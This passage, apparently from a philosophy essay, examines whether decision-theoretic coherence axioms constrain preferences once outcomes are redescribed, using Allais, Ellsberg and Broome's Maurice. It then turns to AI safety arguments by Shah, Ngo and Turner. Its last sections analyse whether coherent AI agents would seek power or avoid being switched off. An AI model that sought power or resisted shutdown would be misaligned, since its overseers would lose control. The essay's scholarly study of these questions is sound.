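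In the Allais case, they find a dilemma. One theory of regret measures how far an option falls short of the best alternative in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is u(500) − u(100) for S₁ and u(100) − u(0) for R₁. These values are the same for S₂ and R₂, because balls 12–100 produce no regret in either choice. An agent who follows this theory and takes S₁ must therefore also take S₂, which satisfies the sure-thing principle but does not yield Allais's choices of S₁ and R₂.

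Disappointment depends on how a prize compares with what the same gamble might have paid. R₁ has expected winnings of 139 million and R₂ of 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with R₁. Baccelli and Mongin subtract a penalty for disappointment from the utility of each prize and then judge gambles by their worst result. This rule does not yield Allais's choices, contrary to what they say. It favours S₂ over R₂, because the worst result of S₂ is less disappointing. Averaging the penalised utilities does yield his choices. If the utilities are still 0, 1 and 2 and, for simplicity, the penalty is 0.2 for any prize below the expected winnings, R₁ is worth 0.91, against 1 for S₁, and R₂ is worth 0.02, against −0.068 for S₂. But changing the prize on balls 12–100 has then reversed the preference, which violates the sure-thing principle.

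Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, add an argument from compound lotteries. The argument uses a ticket that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. R₁ is equivalent to an 11 per cent chance of this ticket and otherwise 100 million, while R₂ is equivalent to the same chance of the ticket and otherwise nothing. Someone who gets the ticket and loses has missed 500 million in either case, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason for the loss to hurt more in one than in the other. This is plausible for disappointment but less convincing for regret, because someone who turned down a certain fortune could regret it after any number of draws.

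The most successful redescription concerns a problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which could be black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires black to be more likely than red.

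Decision theorists have separated uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball comes out. On one kind of theory, the agent works out a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, applies a curved function to the results, and averages them. Suppose that the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black–black, black–yellow, yellow–black or yellow–yellow, that winning has utility 1 and losing 0, and that the function is the square root. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn, and scores about 0.58. A bet on black wins with probability 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the urn, and scores about 0.49. "Black or yellow" scores about 0.82 and "red or yellow" about 0.80, so the agent has both of Ellsberg's preferences.

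Baccelli and Mongin count this as a near success, but it comes from redescribing the states and revising the theory rather than relabelling the prizes. The sure-thing principle holds for each uncertainty separately but not for the two together. They conclude that one must choose between defending the axioms and defending the preferences that violate them.

### Utility over everything the agent cares about

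Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, considers the disagreement largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they define utility over material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals given one's information, so they think utility should cover everything the agent ultimately cares about. An outcome might then be a complete possible world. On that approach, the regret was already part of the outcome, and the critics left it out by listing only sums of money.

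This removes much of the Allais dilemma. The disappointed agent assigns a utility to each combination of prize and disappointment and prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. She violates the sure-thing principle only if we write her outcomes as sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin are right that the principle then does not explain her choices, but an axiom can be neutral about an end without explaining why anyone has it. Schwarz accepts that his version of the theory predicts nothing by itself. Any behaviour fits it, since an agent's sole goal might be to behave that way.

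Buchak's theory of risk is a harder test because it doesn't involve regret or disappointment. Her agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst result and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p² and the same utilities 0, 1 and 2, R₁ is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, less than S₁'s 1. R₂ is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, more than S₂'s 0.11² = 0.0121. The agent therefore makes Allais's choices, even though she may want only money.

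In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), Pettigrew argues that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory permits. The method, from the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), assigns a utility to each pair of a prize and the act that produced it. This is the utility of getting the prize for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the act's risks. For R₁, the factor is 1.09 for the 100 million prize and 0.1 for the 500 million prize, so the new utilities are 1.09 and 0.2, and their expectation is again 0.9901.

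Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, grants that this assignment is consistent, but objects that the numbers do not correspond to anything the agent prefers. Her objection applies to R₁, where the 100 million now has a higher utility than the 500 million, although the agent would rather win more. If we subtract 1 from all the original utilities, which changes none of her preferences, the new utilities become 0 for the 100 million and 0.1 for the 500 million, so their order reverses.

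Buchak also objects that the pairs mix means with ends. The post's reply draws on Bernard Williams, who thought it reasonable to mind a death at one's own hands more than the same death at someone else's. People can therefore care about their acts as well as the results, but it doesn't follow that everyone who avoids risk cares about risk for its own sake.

### How much of the charge survives

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define its ends, or whether the agent values prospects only for what they may lead to. We should ask this about Allais's cautious gambler. If she wants certainty for its own sake, it is one of her ends, and the description of her outcomes should include it. If she wants only money but gives extra weight to bad results, the axioms forbid her way of pursuing money but not the end itself.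 Buchak believes that pursuing money this way can be rational, and she may be right, but that is a dispute about means.

Politeness and fairness are easier cases, since people plainly value them for their own sake. Hampton's objection therefore works against a theory whose outcomes are only slices of cake or sums of money, because such a theory assumes nothing else matters. The objection fails if the outcomes include whatever the agent cares about.

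Absolute priority is different, because no redescription of the outcomes can help. Expected utility theory gives every lottery a single number, with higher numbers for preferred lotteries. For any probability q above zero, the agent who puts lives before paperclips prefers a lottery that yields A with probability q and otherwise C to one that yields B with probability q and otherwise C, so there must be a gap between their numbers. Gaps for different values of q cannot overlap, since the agent always prefers a higher chance of saving the life. Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of q would need its own fraction. But there are uncountably many values of q and only countably many fractions, so no such numbers can represent this agent's preferences.

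Expected utility theory can approximate absolute priorities. An agent that values a life at a million paperclips would accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of losing a life for a hundred paperclips, while an agent that gives life absolute priority would accept no risk. Someone who crosses a road for a ten-dollar bill evidently has no such priority, but that does not make absolute priorities incoherent. Someone who finds them reasonable can drop the continuity axiom, keep the others, and compare lotteries by one expected utility, using a second only to break ties.

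Continuity forbids giving any end absolute priority over another, whether lives over paperclips or paperclips over lives. So it restricts how an agent weighs its ends against each other, not what they are about, and content neutrality still holds. But this will not satisfy someone who thinks a life must never be traded, because for them refusing to trade is part of what it means to value a life.

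## Broome's argument that coherence is empty without judgements about ends

Describing the outcomes more finely cleared the mother of incoherence when she tossed a coin, but the same method can clear anyone. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome argued that axioms such as transitivity forbid nothing unless we limit which differences make two outcomes distinct, and that we can set this limit only by judging which differences it is rational to care about. If he is right, nobody can treat the axioms as real constraints on preferences and stay neutral about ends.

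In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that if we may interpret consequences however we like, decision theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted by Baccelli and Mongin). Broome turned this worry into an argument against the moderate Humean, who holds that any preference is rational as long as it coheres with the agent's other preferences.

### Maurice's holiday

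Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who can spend his holiday at home (H), in Rome (R) or mountaineering (M). When offered two of these options, he chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. His preferences therefore form the cycle H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice replies that he cares about more than the destination. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore counts two outcomes where we counted one: home when the alternative is Rome (Hᵣ) and home when the alternative is mountaineering (Hₘ). His preferences are now

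Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

which is an ordinary ranking. If we give the four outcomes utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, he picks the option with the higher utility every time.

We could have removed the cycle by splitting Rome or mountaineering instead. Splitting Rome gives Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ, where Rₘ is Rome when the alternative is mountaineering and Rₕ is Rome when the alternative is home.

The method would work even if Maurice had no good story about cowardice. We can take anyone's choices between pairs of options, however erratic, and describe each outcome as an option together with the alternative to it. We give an outcome utility 1 if the person would choose that option over that alternative, 0 if they would choose the alternative, and ½ if they are indifferent. The person then always chooses an outcome with the highest available utility, and preferences that follow these utilities cannot form a cycle.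 With three options there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict. For longer menus, we include the whole menu in the description. For choices under risk, we can include the gamble that a prize came from, as Pettigrew did in his reply to Buchak.

### The argument step by step

Slightly shortened, Mamou's reconstruction of Broome's argument runs as follows:

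1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem to violate transitivity, but they satisfy it once we split home into two outcomes.
3. If people may split outcomes however they like, they can remove any cycle in this way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
4. To prevent this, we must either disallow some splits or require people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes they have split.
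5. A moderate Humean can do neither.
6. A moderate Humean must therefore accept that transitivity forbids nothing, which makes her an extreme Humean.

Broome offered a remedy of each kind. His principle of individuation treats two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is not rational to care about looking like a coward, then Hᵣ and Hₘ are the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic again.

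The alternative is a rational requirement of indifference. Maurice may then distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes, but he must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational. On the same supposition about cowardice, he must be indifferent between Hᵣ and Hₘ. But he also has Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, so he violates transitivity.

Both remedies lead to the same conclusion about Maurice, and under either he can be rational. Broome left open whether he is. If it is sensible to mind looking like a coward, Hᵣ and Hₘ are different outcomes, he may prefer Hᵣ, and there is no cycle. The argument depends on the fact that someone has to decide whether minding this is sensible.

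A Humean cannot accept a requirement of indifference, because it rules out a preference as irrational in itself, whatever else the person wants. The principle of individuation relies on the same judgement. A Humean could adopt its wording, but since she thinks it can be rational to prefer anything to anything, it would let her split outcomes by any difference between them. Broome concluded, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

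Moderate Humeans also accept a constraint that links means to ends. As *Can a Humean be moderate?* states it, if you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, it is irrational to prefer the second action to the first, provided you have no intrinsic preference between the actions themselves. Anyone accused of breaking this rule can reply that they have such a preference. Unless something counts against that reply, the rule is as empty as transitivity.

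Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" in the principle of individuation could mean two things. On a thin reading, a preference is rational if it coheres with the person's other attitudes. On a thick reading, it must also be justified. A guest who never takes the largest slice of cake is rational on the thin reading if her choices make sense given a norm of politeness. On the thick reading, politeness must also have been appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps politeness itself needs a justification. Baccelli and Mongin prefer the thin reading, on the grounds that decision theory mostly studies that kind of rationality. But Broome needs the thick one, because any choice makes sense given some imaginable preference.

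### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Transitivity still forbids some combinations of preferences after the split. Maurice now has four outcomes, which form six pairs, but he could face a choice between the two outcomes in only three of those pairs.

| Pair | Could Maurice choose between them? | What transitivity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hᵣ and R | Yes | Nothing; he prefers Hᵣ |
| R and M | Yes | Nothing; he prefers R |
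| M and Hₘ | Yes | Nothing; he prefers M |
| Hᵣ and M | No | Hᵣ ≻ M |
| R and Hₘ | No | R ≻ Hₘ |
| Hᵣ and Hₘ | No | Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ |

Hᵣ is staying at home when the alternative is Rome, so nobody can offer Maurice a choice between Hᵣ and M, where the alternative would be mountaineering. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face the corresponding choice. He concludes that a Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences. Maurice's three choices are beyond criticism by themselves, but they commit him to three further preferences, which he might not have.

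Whether this helps the Humean depends on what a preference is. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts the economists' view that a preference is a disposition to choose, which makes it hard to say what preferring Hᵣ to M would mean for Maurice. If a preference is a judgement, Maurice can prefer Hᵣ to M by thinking that a week at home, with no mountaineering trip to turn down, would be better than a week on a mountain. So a Humean who wants transitivity to forbid anything must accept what Hubin concluded from the case of the man in the spa, that there is more to preference than choice.

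### Dreier's question

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hoped to show that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and thought that a Humean account of rationality would have to rely on it heavily. He replied to Broome that Maurice is rational if he prefers mountaineering to home because it matters to him that home is the alternative. Maurice is irrational if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home. On this view, Maurice must actually have a preference that makes sense of his choices, and it is not enough that someone could have one.

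Two men could make the same three choices for different reasons. Anxious Maurice dreads looking like a coward, and would much rather be at home with no mountaineering trip to turn down than be on a mountain. Oblivious Maurice doesn't care what he turned down, so for him Hᵣ ∼ Hₘ, and he violates transitivity just as he would under Broome's requirement of indifference. But he actually is indifferent, without anyone requiring him to be, so Dreier can condemn him without judging whether it is sensible to fear looking like a coward.

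This works only if we count not caring about a difference as indifference, and not as a gap in oblivious Maurice's preferences. Most decision theorists allow gaps that could be filled coherently, and filling this one with Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ would make his preferences coherent. But it seems reasonable to count him as indifferent. Someone who doesn't care which of two identical cups she drinks from is indifferent between them, even if she has never considered the question.

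Baccelli and Mongin think the best of the proposed principles is one that Buchak extracted from Dreier's paper, on which outcomes differ if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. Applying this principle need not be circular, even though the agent needs two outcomes before he can prefer one to the other. We can start from the finest description anyone can think of and merge the outcomes between which the agent is indifferent.

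### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou agrees with Dreier that Broome's remedies are too strict, but rejects Dreier's test, which he takes to be whether Maurice prefers Hᵣ to M. He offers two counterexamples.

Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, because she is sensitive to an old rivalry between Italy and her own country. So given a choice between the two, she stays at home. She seems as rational as Maurice. Yet she prefers skiing to being at home, whatever the alternative to home was, so she prefers M to Hᵣ. Mamou concludes that a person can be rational without passing the test.

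Alanis is like Mauricette in every respect, except that she prefers Hᵣ to M, because she values the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than skiing. She passes the test. But her cycle of choices comes from her feeling about going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, which the test doesn't check. Mamou infers that passing the test doesn't show that a person is rational either.

Mauricette's case is a counterexample to a test that always concerns home, but not to the idea behind the test. Mauricette cares about the difference between two ways of being in Rome, so her ranking is Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ. This ranking commits her to preferring Rₘ to H, although nobody could offer her that choice. She loves Rome more than skiing and skiing more than home, so she does prefer Rₘ to H and has the preferences that her way of splitting the outcomes implies.

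Alanis is a weaker counterexample, because her preferences over the finer outcomes contain no cycle and a moderate Humean asks for nothing more. Mamou is right that the test does not detect her motive, but a person's preferences can be coherent whether or not we know her motives. A better reason to think the test insufficient is that it checks only one of the three pairs that Maurice cannot choose between. Someone who prefers Hᵣ to M might also prefer Hₘ to R, which would create a new cycle, R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ ≻ R.

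The obvious repair is to check every pair. Mamou objects that this asks too much, because people would have to compare many impossible alternatives before they could call themselves rational. Ten holiday options give 45 pairs that someone could choose between. If we count each option as a different outcome for each alternative it could be chosen over, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs. Nobody has considered them all, and it would be odd if rationality required that.

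### Pettit's properties

Philip Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991) suggests a way to avoid most of these comparisons. Pettit argued that people want prospects because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but going will disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. The outing therefore has one property that John wants and another that he doesn't. Decision theory starts from his attitude to the whole prospect and doesn't determine when two prospects count as the same. Pettit concluded that the theory depends on everyday psychology to supply the properties that matter to people.

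On Buchak's formulation of this idea, outcomes differ if and only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Hₘ makes Maurice look like a coward, and Hᵣ doesn't. For Mauricette and Alanis, the property is homesickness, which Rₕ has and Rₘ lacks. A short list of likes and dislikes accounts for each agent's whole ranking, so we don't need to ask any of them to rank thousands of impossible pairs.

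Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs from relying on the agent's actual preferences. The properties a person cares about are her reasons for her preferences, so both approaches should lead to the same description. They do seem to lead to the same description, but from different evidence. We can learn that Maurice hates looking like a coward from how he behaves at work or on the road, without looking at his preferences about holidays.

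Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives another reason to start from properties. She imagines choosing coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. She isn't indifferent, since she would have made the same choice even if her flatmate had mislaid the drink she wanted. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her preferences are inconsistent. To represent them as consistent, her flatmate must include in the outcomes the important meeting on the second day, for which she wanted to stay calm. To cover other mornings, he must also include how nice the tea is, whether the milk is running out and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. So ordinary uses of decision theory also need detailed descriptions of outcomes.

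But Thoma doubts that people have preferences between such detailed outcomes, especially when they choose without much thought. She thinks they have simpler attitudes, such as liking coffee and wanting to be calm. She therefore recommends treating the preferences in decision theory as summaries of choices. If she is right, it is a mistake to look for Maurice's preference between Hᵣ and M, since there is no choice for it to summarize. His dislike of looking like a coward is one of these simpler attitudes, and it is enough to distinguish him from oblivious Maurice.

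An unreasonable person can also appeal to properties. "Being at home when Rome is the alternative" is a property, and someone could want it for no further reason. Broome would call that preference irrational, but a Humean has to accept it if the person really has it.

### Mamou's division of labour

Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball assumes that you care about the money and not about how pretty the ball is. Every description of a decision problem likewise assumes that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Without this assumption, there would be no point in following the theory, and people could always blame the description for their own bad reasoning.

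Mamou applies this to Maurice. The descriptions with three outcomes and with four cannot both be right about what Maurice cares about, and he is irrational if the first is right but rational if the second is. We can use decision theory to assess his preferences under each description, but not to determine which description is correct. Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of representation. He argues that moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences over outcomes already described, so it implies neither that there are limits on how to describe them nor that there are none. If Mamou is right, the fifth step of Broome's argument is false.

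An experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much the description matters. People chose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The options are the same if all that matters is how many people live. Mamou points out that anyone who calls these preferences inconsistent is therefore assuming that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome for the people choosing.

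Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because it gives the same advice however finely one divides up the possibilities. In that theory, people have preferences between propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

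Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C given H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C given H).

Suppose Maurice assigns Rome a desirability of 2, mountaineering 1, and staying at home 3 if he doesn't look like a coward and 0 if he does. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that he will look like a coward by staying at home, home has an expected desirability of 1.5, between mountaineering and Rome. When the alternative is Rome, he knows that nobody will think him a coward for staying at home, so home is worth 3 and he stays. When the alternative is mountaineering, he is sure that people will think him a coward for staying, so home is worth 0 and he goes mountaineering. These are the choices Broome described, and his preferences contain no cycle. But the calculation works only because Maurice cares about whether he looks like a coward. Mamou concludes that we still have to ask which features of his options belong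 in the problem.

Mamou is right that the axioms contain no judgement about which differences matter. But Broome's moderate Humean claims that no preference is irrational by itself, which is a claim about rationality as a whole. If the best theory of representation ruled out some concerns as unreasonable, the Humean would be wrong even though the axioms would be unchanged. Mamou grants that an argument against Humeans might succeed at the earlier stage of representation.

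### Content without judging ends, and the cost

A moderate Humean can therefore reject the fourth step of Broome's argument, which assumes that only a standard of reasonable concern can stop people from splitting outcomes. The agent's actual concerns can stop them too. Transitivity then forbids Maurice to make his three choices while not caring which alternative he turned down. This is a real restriction, since oblivious Maurice violates it, and it is neutral about ends. It would apply equally to someone who cared about the colour of the hotel curtains rather than about looking like a coward.

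The drawback is that we can no longer show from choices alone that anyone has violated transitivity. Even if we watch Maurice go round his cycle a hundred times, we can't tell whether he is anxious or oblivious. Further choices do provide some evidence. Anxious Maurice would rather spend the week at home without hearing about the mountaineering trip, because once he hears about it he will feel that he has to go. He might pay a friend not to invite him. Oblivious Maurice, who prefers mountaineering to home and doesn't mind how he comes to be at home, would welcome the invitation. But someone determined to defend oblivious Maurice could split the outcomes of this choice too, and of any later choice.

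We could also ask the agent whether he distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does, and whether he ranks them as the theorist supposes. These are separate questions, since a guest might know which slice politeness requires her to take and not care. Baccelli and Mongin think asking works in simple cases. It is less useful in Allais's problem. The gambler may say that she would have regretted losing, but she is unlikely to have a view on whether winning nothing with regret is a separate outcome, since theorists invented that description. When it is impractical to ask, Baccelli and Mongin would let the theorist attribute whatever concern makes sense of the choices. This is sensible when someone turns down tea in a house with cocaine, but if theorists did it every time, they would never find anyone incoherent.

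The theory becomes testable again if the theorist commits in advance to a list of what the agent cares about. A model of Thoma's breakfasts that includes only taste and caffeine makes definite predictions. If she drank tea one morning to save the last of the coffee for her flatmate, that would refute the model, but it wouldn't show whether her preferences were incoherent or the list was too short. To settle that, her flatmate would need to know what she cares about, without needing to decide whether she ought to care about it.

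## Whether every behaviour is coherent once preferences range over histories

The most detailed way to describe an outcome is as a history, which is a complete course of events rather than the state of the world at one moment. A history includes every action the agent takes and everything it observes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so an agent can have coherent preferences over histories. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we can then infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from its coherence, because whatever it does maximizes some utility function over histories.

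Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a highly optimized AI agent will look coherent to us, because incoherent preferences lead to waste and strong optimization should remove any waste we could spot. Many readers concluded that such an agent would relentlessly pursue some goal. Shah accepted that the agent would look coherent, but denied that it would therefore have to pursue anything we would recognize as a goal.

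### A robot that only twitches

One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. Suppose it twitches left or right, sees a lamp turn red or green, and twitches once more. A policy gives an agent's next action for every possible course of events so far. This robot's policy is to twitch left, and then to twitch right if the lamp is red and left if it is green. If it twitched right at the start, it would twitch left afterwards, whatever the lamp's colour.

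Shah's construction gives the robot utility 1 for each action that matches its policy and 0 for any other action. Adding up the two steps gives the utility of each history:

| First twitch | Lamp | Utility if it then twitches left | Utility if it then twitches right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red | 1 | 2 |
| Left | Green | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Red | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Green | 1 | 0 |

The robot gets a utility of 2 if it follows its policy, whichever colour the lamp turns, so its expected utility is 2 however likely each colour is. Every history in which it departs from the policy is worth less. The robot therefore maximizes expected utility, even if it consists of only a motor and a light sensor.

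The scoring needs a small correction if some histories last longer than others. If twitching right at the start would keep the robot running for another hundred steps, it could collect more utility by breaking its policy once and following it from then on. We can prevent this by giving it no utility for any step after it first breaks the policy.

The same construction works for things that nobody would call agents. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the effects it actually has and 0 to any others.

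### Observed behaviour, policies and preferences

People often sum up Shah's point as "any behaviour is coherent", which could mean any of the following:

- Any observed behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories.
- Any policy maximizes some utility function over histories.
- Any preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy the axioms.

The claim about observed behaviour is true, because the agent might rank the history that occurred above all others, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Suppose we saw the robot twitch left, then the lamp turn red, then the robot twitch right. We can give that history utility 1 and every other history 0. Twitching left was then the only way to have a chance of utility 1, and twitching right after the red light secured it. But this utility function doesn't determine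 what the robot would have done if the lamp had turned green.

The claim about policies is stronger, because a policy covers the green lamp too. Shah's construction proves it for any policy that doesn't involve chance. If the robot tossed a coin to decide which way to twitch, its expected utility would be the average of what it gets from each twitch, which can't be higher than both. The coin-tossing robot still maximizes a utility function that makes it indifferent between the two twitches, but no utility function makes tossing the coin better than every alternative.

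The claim about preferences is false. Take three histories from the table:

- A: left, red, right
- B: left, green, left
- C: right, red, left

Suppose A, B and C are complete histories, and an agent prefers A to B but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. The first preference requires u(A) > u(B). The second requires ½u(B) + ½u(C) > ½u(A) + ½u(C), and so u(B) > u(A). No utility function can satisfy both, and the agent violates independence. The mother with one treat and two children could avoid the violation by describing her outcomes in more detail, but this agent can't, because a complete history already includes everything that happens.

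The axioms rule out some preferences over histories but no policies, because the preferences they rule out, like some of Maurice's about holidays, concern choices that nobody could offer. Suppose an agent chooses between two lotteries by pressing one of two buttons. Every history includes which button it pressed, so the two lotteries have no history in common. The example required C to be a possible result of both lotteries, so nobody could offer that choice.

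### Utility over states of the world

We can get predictions about behaviour by assuming that the agent cares only about states of the world. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about histories, they may simply like round trips. Suppose instead that each city has a fixed value for every day spent there, and that the traveller can always stay where they are. A traveller who likes one city best should go there and stay, and one who likes them all equally should stay put and keep their money. A traveller who values money and keeps making the round trip is not maximizing any utility function of this kind.

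Ngo doubts that the assumption is justified. No coherence theorem implies that utility must depend on states, or that an agent must keep the same utility function over time. The assumption also excludes ordinary human ends. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who care about keeping their promises also care about how the present came about.

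Even if we make the assumption, we may learn little from the traveller's trip, because no state recurs exactly. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of Berkeley. It might prefer being there with those memories to being there without them, and $150 might be a fair price. To call it incoherent, we have to treat the two visits as the same state, and so decide that the sunburn and the memories don't matter. That is the kind of judgement Broome thought we could not avoid. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, but stood by the broad argument.

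### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, uses a similar restriction. The system receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximize the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on anything earlier.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. Suppose a Markov reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal. Then left and up must both be best moves in every square. A robot that goes left in some squares and up in others therefore earns just as much reward, although it fails at the task.

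To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found sets for which no Markov reward could make all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

This restricts the combinations of policies that a reward can favour, but hardly restricts which single policies it can favour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a reward that is 0 for the actions a policy takes in each state and −1 for all others. This is Shah's construction with states in place of histories. A robot that always twitches the same way in the same state still perfectly maximizes such a reward. If anything rules out this behaviour, it is a further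 assumption that rewards depend on the results of twitching and not on the twitching itself.

The restriction on combinations also disappears if we can redefine the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that a simple procedure for constructing a new state resolves one of the counterexamples. In the grid example, the state could include the direction of the robot's first move, and we could reward the robot for repeating it. But a state that records enough of the past is effectively a history.

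### Assuming that more is better

An agent that is indifferent between everything cannot make a bad choice. If the traveller cares about neither cities nor money, then circling the Bay and staying at home both maximize its utility. Indifference therefore makes any behaviour coherent, even when utility is restricted to states.

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a shopper's purchases maximize a utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, notes that without further restrictions the answer is always yes, because a constant function fits any set of purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat avoids this by assuming that, for any basket of goods, the shopper would prefer some slightly different one. The assumption holds if more is always better.

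Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 in one week, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. The next week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she spends $10 on four apples and two pears. In the first week she could have bought the second basket for $8 and had enough left for another pear. If more is better, she must like the first basket more than the second. But in the second week she could have bought the first basket for $8 and added an apple, so she must also like the second basket more than the first. No utility function on which more is better fits her purchases. Afriat proved that only contradictions of this sort, which may involve a longer chain of baskets, can prevent a fit.

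The theorem therefore gives coherence testable consequences, but only if we assume something about what the shopper wants and count a basket as the same outcome in both weeks. A shopper who enjoys fruit more when it is expensive could make these purchases without being inconsistent.

### Typical utility functions and the search for power

Another response is to ask whether many utility functions fit an agent's behaviour, or whether a simple one does, instead of whether any does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that everything maximizes some utility function, but argues that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed to anyone who finds it useful to model the agent as a maximizer. Nobody would model the twitching robot that way, because we had to know its policy before we could write down its utility function, so the function could not help us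 predict anything.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure along these lines. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from picking a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, rather than from picking a policy at random. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states each and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more. However, the measure depends on how the reward functions are drawn. If most of them rewarded staying still, policies that stayed still would seem more goal-directed.

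Alex Turner studies when AI systems would seek power, which is roughly the ability to bring about many different results. To find out what coherent agents typically do, Turner compared each utility function with all the versions of it produced by relabelling outcomes, as in the proof that the axioms allow any favourite. Often most of these versions favour staying alive and keeping options open.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off or stay on, and then issues the command "left" or "right". Its screen shows the command if the robot is on and stays dark otherwise, so there are three possible screen histories. Three different utilities can be assigned to these histories in six ways, and in four of them the robot's favourite history requires staying on.

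If utility also depends on the robot's commands, and the robot formally issues a second command even when it is off, then "off, then left" and "off, then right" become different histories, although nothing visible distinguishes them. There are now four histories, and 24 ways to assign four different utilities to them. The robot's favourite history requires staying on in 12 of these assignments and switching off in the other 12, so the tendency to stay on has disappeared. Turner showed that this holds in general for utilities over histories of actions and observations, because every action leaves equally many histories open. Coherence over such histories is therefore not evidence that an agent will seek power.

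Where the tendency exists, it concerns how many relabellings favour power. We can use it to predict what an actual agent will do only if the agent's ends are about as likely to be one relabelling as another, and designers do not choose ends at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that if such results rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments, they give only limited support to the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It defends a version of the idea, but also proves that no notion of power that would be useful for most goals can rank all of an agent's options. So in many situations, knowing that an agent seeks power would not let us predict what it will do.

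### Grace's reply

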